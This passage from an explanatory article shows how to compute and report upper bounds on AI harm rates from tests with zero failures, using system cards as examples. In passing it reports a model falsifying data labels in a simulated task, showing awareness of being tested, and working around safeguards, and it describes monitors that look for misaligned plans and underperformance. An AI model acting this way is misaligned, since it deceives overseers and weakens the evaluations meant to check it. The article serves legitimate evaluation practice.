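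The mean and the bound can rank systems differently. Suppose system A had 10,000 clean runs and system B had one failure in 20,000. Under the uniform prior, both have a posterior mean of about 1 in 10,000, but the 95% bound is 3.0 in 10,000 for A and 2.4 in 10,000 for B. If the bound must be below 2.5 in 10,000, B passes despite its failure and A does not. This is reasonable because B had twice as many runs.

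A test that allows no failures can also reject a good system by chance. To show a bound of 3 in 10,000, a developer could plan 10,000 runs and allow no failures, or plan about 15,800 and allow one. A system with a true rate of 1 in 20,000 would pass the first test 61% of the time and the second 81% of the time. The developer must choose the plan before testing, for the same reason that restarting after a failure invalidates the bound.

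Showing that a new version is safer than an old one takes much more testing than bounding the harm rate of one version. Kaur calculates that 299 clean runs can show that a rate is below 1 in 100, but that an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 requires about 3,679 prompts for each version. If both versions had 10,000 clean runs, the tests would give no evidence that the new one is safer.

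### How developers report zero results

Readers can calculate a bound only if they know how many trials there were and what counted as a trial. Published results often lack this information. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) described an industry habit of highlighting the best score without necessarily checking whether its difference from the others was statistically significant. Kaur's preliminary review covered nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published about their models between 2023 and 2025. Only one harm rate in them came with exact numbers of failures and trials, and none of the documents gave the information needed to correct for correlation.

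*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) audited which safety figures were publicly available for a set of models. It found single-attempt attack success rates for 70% of the models but 100-attempt rates for only 20%, so readers usually can't tell how a model holds up against a persistent attacker. Documentation for agents is even scarcer. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of 30 leading agents had published formal safety and evaluation documents of their own.

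Recent system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, are better but uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% intervals for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. It also reports a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks in which the monitor raised no flags at the highest severity level, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. If the tasks were independent and the monitor missed no such actions, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5.5 in 100,000 on their rate. OpenAI cautions that the simulation does not directly measure safety outside the company, because internal and external use differ.

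The same card includes a test by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, but in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm false labels would do. The bound from the 20,000 clean runs is 1.5 in 10,000 and applies only to that task and prompt. Apollo also found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo therefore doesn't consider the low rates of misbehavior substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

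Other zeros are harder to use because they are reported without counts. A table of results from simulated workplaces gives Astra's rates only as percentages, with 0.0% for four kinds of unintended outcome, including service disruption. When the model was also instructed to ask users for approval, its rate of service disruption was 0.3%. The instructions probably did not cause disruption, so the 0.0% may have been luck. If the 0.3% was a single case, that test had between about 290 and 400 runs, and a clean test of that size would give an upper bound of around 1%.

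OpenAI revised the card six days after publication to emphasize that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. This warning is useful, but readers also need the number of trials to judge how much evidence a result of zero failures provides.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which preceded the current versions. Its summary reports that the model worked around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Monitoring found no cases of deliberate underperformance or overtly malicious action. The summary doesn't give the number of completions, so readers can't calculate a bound from it alone.

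A small test can still be reported well. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) studies damage by AI agents and gives the number of failures, the number of runs and a 95% interval for every task. Where an agent did no damage in eight runs, the table shows 0/8, an interval from 0 to 36.9%, and the label "no damage observed", so readers can see that the clean result doesn't prove the agent is safe.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Kaur's template for clean results has 22 fields, including the trial unit, the correlation between responses and the reasons for choosing τ. Kaur argues that developers already have most of this information, so reporting it would take little effort.

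### A model report for the running example

Suppose the developer used each of 10,000 prompts once, so the bound needs no correction for repeated prompts. The report could begin like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trial | One response to one prompt |
| Failure | A response that gives full or partial help with a prohibited request |
| Inputs | 10,000 prompts drawn at random from last month's English conversations with the previous version, at most one per user |
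| Judge | A program that caught 160 of 200 planted harmful outputs |
| Result | No failures in 10,000 trials; the tester excluded no runs |
| Earlier attempts | None; this was the only test of this version, and the developer fixed its length in advance |
| Exact 95% bound | 3.0 in 10,000, if the judge catches every harmful output |
| Corrected 95% bound | 5.0 in 10,000, allowing for outputs the judge misses |

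Dividing the 97.5% bound of 3.7 in 10,000 by 0.74, the lower limit on the share of harmful outputs the judge catches, gives a corrected bound of 5 in 10,000. If the tester had instead run 1,000 prompts ten times each and assumed nothing about how correlated the runs of each prompt were, the corrected bound would have been about 50 in 10,000.

The report should then give the answers under several named priors. These figures assume that the judge catches 80% of harmful outputs, which makes the test equivalent to about 8,000 trials with a perfect judge:

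| Prior | 95% credible bound | Expected failures in 1,000,000 uses | Chance that all 1,000,000 uses are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.7 in 10,000 | 125 | 0.8% |
| Jeffreys | 2.4 in 10,000 | 62 | 9% |
| Uniform in log p, from 1 in a billion to 1 | 0.6 in 10,000 | 11 | 57% |
| Half on zero, half uniform | 0 | 0.02 | 99.99% |

The confidence bound and all four priors support the claim, at a level of at least 95%, that at most 5 in 10,000 responses to prompts like these are harmful in ways the judge can recognize. This still allows an average of up to 500 harmful responses in the million uses. The claim assumes that users send similar prompts and that the system behaves the same in use as it did in the test. It doesn't hold under every prior, since someone already nearly certain that the rate was 6 in 10,000 would still believe that after the test.

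The developer shouldn't claim that the million uses will probably be clean, because that conclusion depends mostly on the prior. A developer who prefers one of the lower estimates can publish it alongside the evidence for the prior.

### Questions to ask about someone else's bound

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department, recommends giving readers enough information to understand and trust a result and use it responsibly. For a bound based on clean runs, a reader can check this by asking:

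- **Can I recalculate it?** The report should give the number of trials, the confidence level and the method. A rate of "0.0%" is not enough.
- **Does a trial match a use?** A bound per response can be far too low for a long conversation or an agent's whole task.
- **How many separate prompts were there?** If the tester repeated prompts or wrote them from templates, the bound needs a correction.
- **Did the judge see every run?** *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) describes how Anthropic's company-wide search for security incidents missed one because it had left out some sessions.
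- **How many harmful outputs does the judge miss?** The developer should have measured this on outputs like those the system would produce, at the threshold used in the test.
- **Were there earlier tests?** A clean series that followed several failed ones supports a higher bound than the same series on its own.
- **What is missing from the test inputs?** New tools, other languages and deliberate attacks can each add risks that the bound doesn't cover.
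- **Would another reasonable prior change the decision?** If so, the evidence for the prior deserves as much scrutiny as the test.
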